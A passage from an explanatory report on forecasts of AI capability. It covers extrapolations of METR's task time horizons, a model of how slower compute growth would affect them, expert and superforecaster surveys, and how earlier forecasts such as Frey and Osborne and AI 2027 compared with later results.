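At four months per doubling, roughly the rate METR (2026) found for models released since 2023, this takes 15 months and gives a date of May 2027. At seven months per doubling, roughly the rate it found for the whole period since 2019, this takes 27 months and gives April 2028. The table also shows other starting points.

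| Starting point | Month-long horizon if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5 hours, the low end of the interval for the same model | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| 3 hours at 50% success, OpenAI's own research tasks, October 2026 | September 2028 | March 2030 |

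Requiring 80% success makes the forecast date 10 to 16 months later. Using OpenAI's research instead of METR's tasks makes it 16 to 23 months later, if the time horizon on that research grows as fast as it does on METR's tasks.

Growth on METR's tasks has so far been closer to the faster rate. The horizon grew from 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra seven months later, or one doubling every four months, although METR used different tasks for the two models. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month of work, by May 2027 at the faster rate or late 2027 at the slower one. For METR's original central date of mid-2029 to be right, growth would now have to slow to one doubling every 16 months.

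Errors in the horizons affect the forecast date less than a change in the growth rate does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too. METR (2026) had already corrected a mistake in its own analysis, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to little more than a month of progress.

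A month may also be a poor threshold because people can often divide month-long projects. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes this point on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but most software projects that would take one person many months consist of pieces that take a few weeks or less. So once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them, some acting as managers, might handle much larger projects. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough could itself be a two-month task. But if it works for many projects, the measured horizon could start to rise much faster without a similar jump in the models' underlying ability.

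### What slower compute growth would change

All these dates assume that the causes of past growth continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what happens if compute grows more slowly. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the methods. Better methods come from experiments, and the model assumes that the amount of compute available for experiments is the only input that limits how fast *A* improves. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow together, a slowdown therefore reduces both *A* and *C*. This leads to a simple rule:

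future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means doublings per year. For example, suppose the horizon doubled every seven months while compute quadrupled each year (two doublings). If compute growth then slowed to one doubling a year, the horizon would take 14 months to double.

The rule works only if every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were trained in nearly the same way. The relation held fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, and ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. But they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

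They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In this forecast, a month-long horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for higher thresholds because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the shrinking gains in the largest models are real, a week-long horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

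By the same reasoning, the faster progress of 2026 makes the 2033 date look too late. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month of work in 2027, before the slowdown begins. The model would then predict delays only for more demanding thresholds, such as a year of work or much higher reliability.

The assumption that experiments are the only limit on better methods also rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI systems doing research improve AI without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version that includes human researchers. If the number of researchers grows at its usual pace, the result hardly changes: halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could change the result much more.

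In *Updates from METR report*, a response to METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson (2026) argues that this has begun to happen. He says extra labor from AI has made research there about twice as fast, and a shortage of compute for experiments has not prevented this. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute limits progress. But he still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, partly because some new methods may work only in larger training runs. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI labor would explain less of it. Whitfill and colleagues' model is therefore a better guide to how much a slowdown in compute could matter than to the year any threshold will be reached.

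### Why the published dates differ

The 88% to 97% success rate that Mertens and colleagues forecast includes answers that are only just good enough to use without edits. The forecast is 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for better ones. They call this an upper-bound scenario because it assumes that recent progress continues, despite several reasons to expect a slowdown. It also extrapolates from five quarters of data to more than four years ahead. If AI research is accelerating, as METR believes, actual success rates could exceed this upper bound.

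In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extended the growth of compute to 2030, then extended the scores on benchmarks where models were already improving. It expects that by then AI will at least be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Epoch declines to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI. It also distinguishes AI's abilities from their effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take so long that any drug approved by 2030 was probably already in development in 2025.

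The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey set a much higher threshold than the other forecasts, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Falling short in a single occupation is therefore enough to delay the date.

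The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The often-quoted median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that it does. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050. Their other answers imply that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

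The high threshold only partly explains the late dates. The panel also estimated when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On METR's trends, it would reach eight hours in 10 to 17 months, sometime in 2027. So the experts expected progress to slow even on a measure whose trend they could look up.

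| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | AI agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | AI completes half of month-long software tasks | Mid-2029, or about 2027 on the faster trend |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same, with slower compute growth | 2033 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 88% to 97% of answers to text assignments are usable without edits | 2030 |
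| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Most of these forecasts are compatible. AI could complete half of month-long programming tasks in 2027, write usable answers to 90% of office assignments in 2030, and still fall short of the best lawyers or managers in 2045.

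The kind of work also matters within a single field. Naam calculates that AI can do research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Other forecasters have inferred lengths 33 and 41 times longer from the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's trend. At four months per doubling, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. But that assumes AI improves as fast on real research as on METR's tasks, and Naam's comparison suggests that it does not.

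### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computerization, basing the figure on judgments about occupations rather than on a trend. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, and thought automation might come within "a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear.

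Many people nevertheless took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. That is evidence against the popular reading, but it is weak evidence against the original claim, which was about what computers could do by about 2033. The ranking of occupations by risk is easier to judge. Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97% probability of automation and mathematicians about 5%. AI systems have since reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while shops still employ millions of cashiers.

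Some forecasts from 2025 were too early, though often only by months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, the newest model at the time, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used a curve on which each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last. According to a comment on tdo's post, the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, so the ninefold error in the horizon amounted to a delay of perhaps half a year. Actual progress has since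 fallen further behind the scenario on longer tasks. Naam reports that the scenario had AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, when METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a week.

Forecasts made in 2026 have more often been too cautious. On January 14, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. About a month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Since ten months of progress remained, Cotra concluded that 24 hours was much too low and raised the guess to more than 100. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, lies between the two forecasts, so the correction may have gone too far.

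Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast even sooner. The panel's experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result for the model that was 18 minutes shorter. The panel has also raised its expectations of AI's effect on society. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often expected it to matter about as much as the most important technology of a century, such as electricity.

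Since METR's report on Anthropic, the shortest forecasts have become even shorter. Kokotajlo, who had lengthened his forecast during 2025, now thinks that "the intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these views, because most of the key evidence from Anthropic is still secret.
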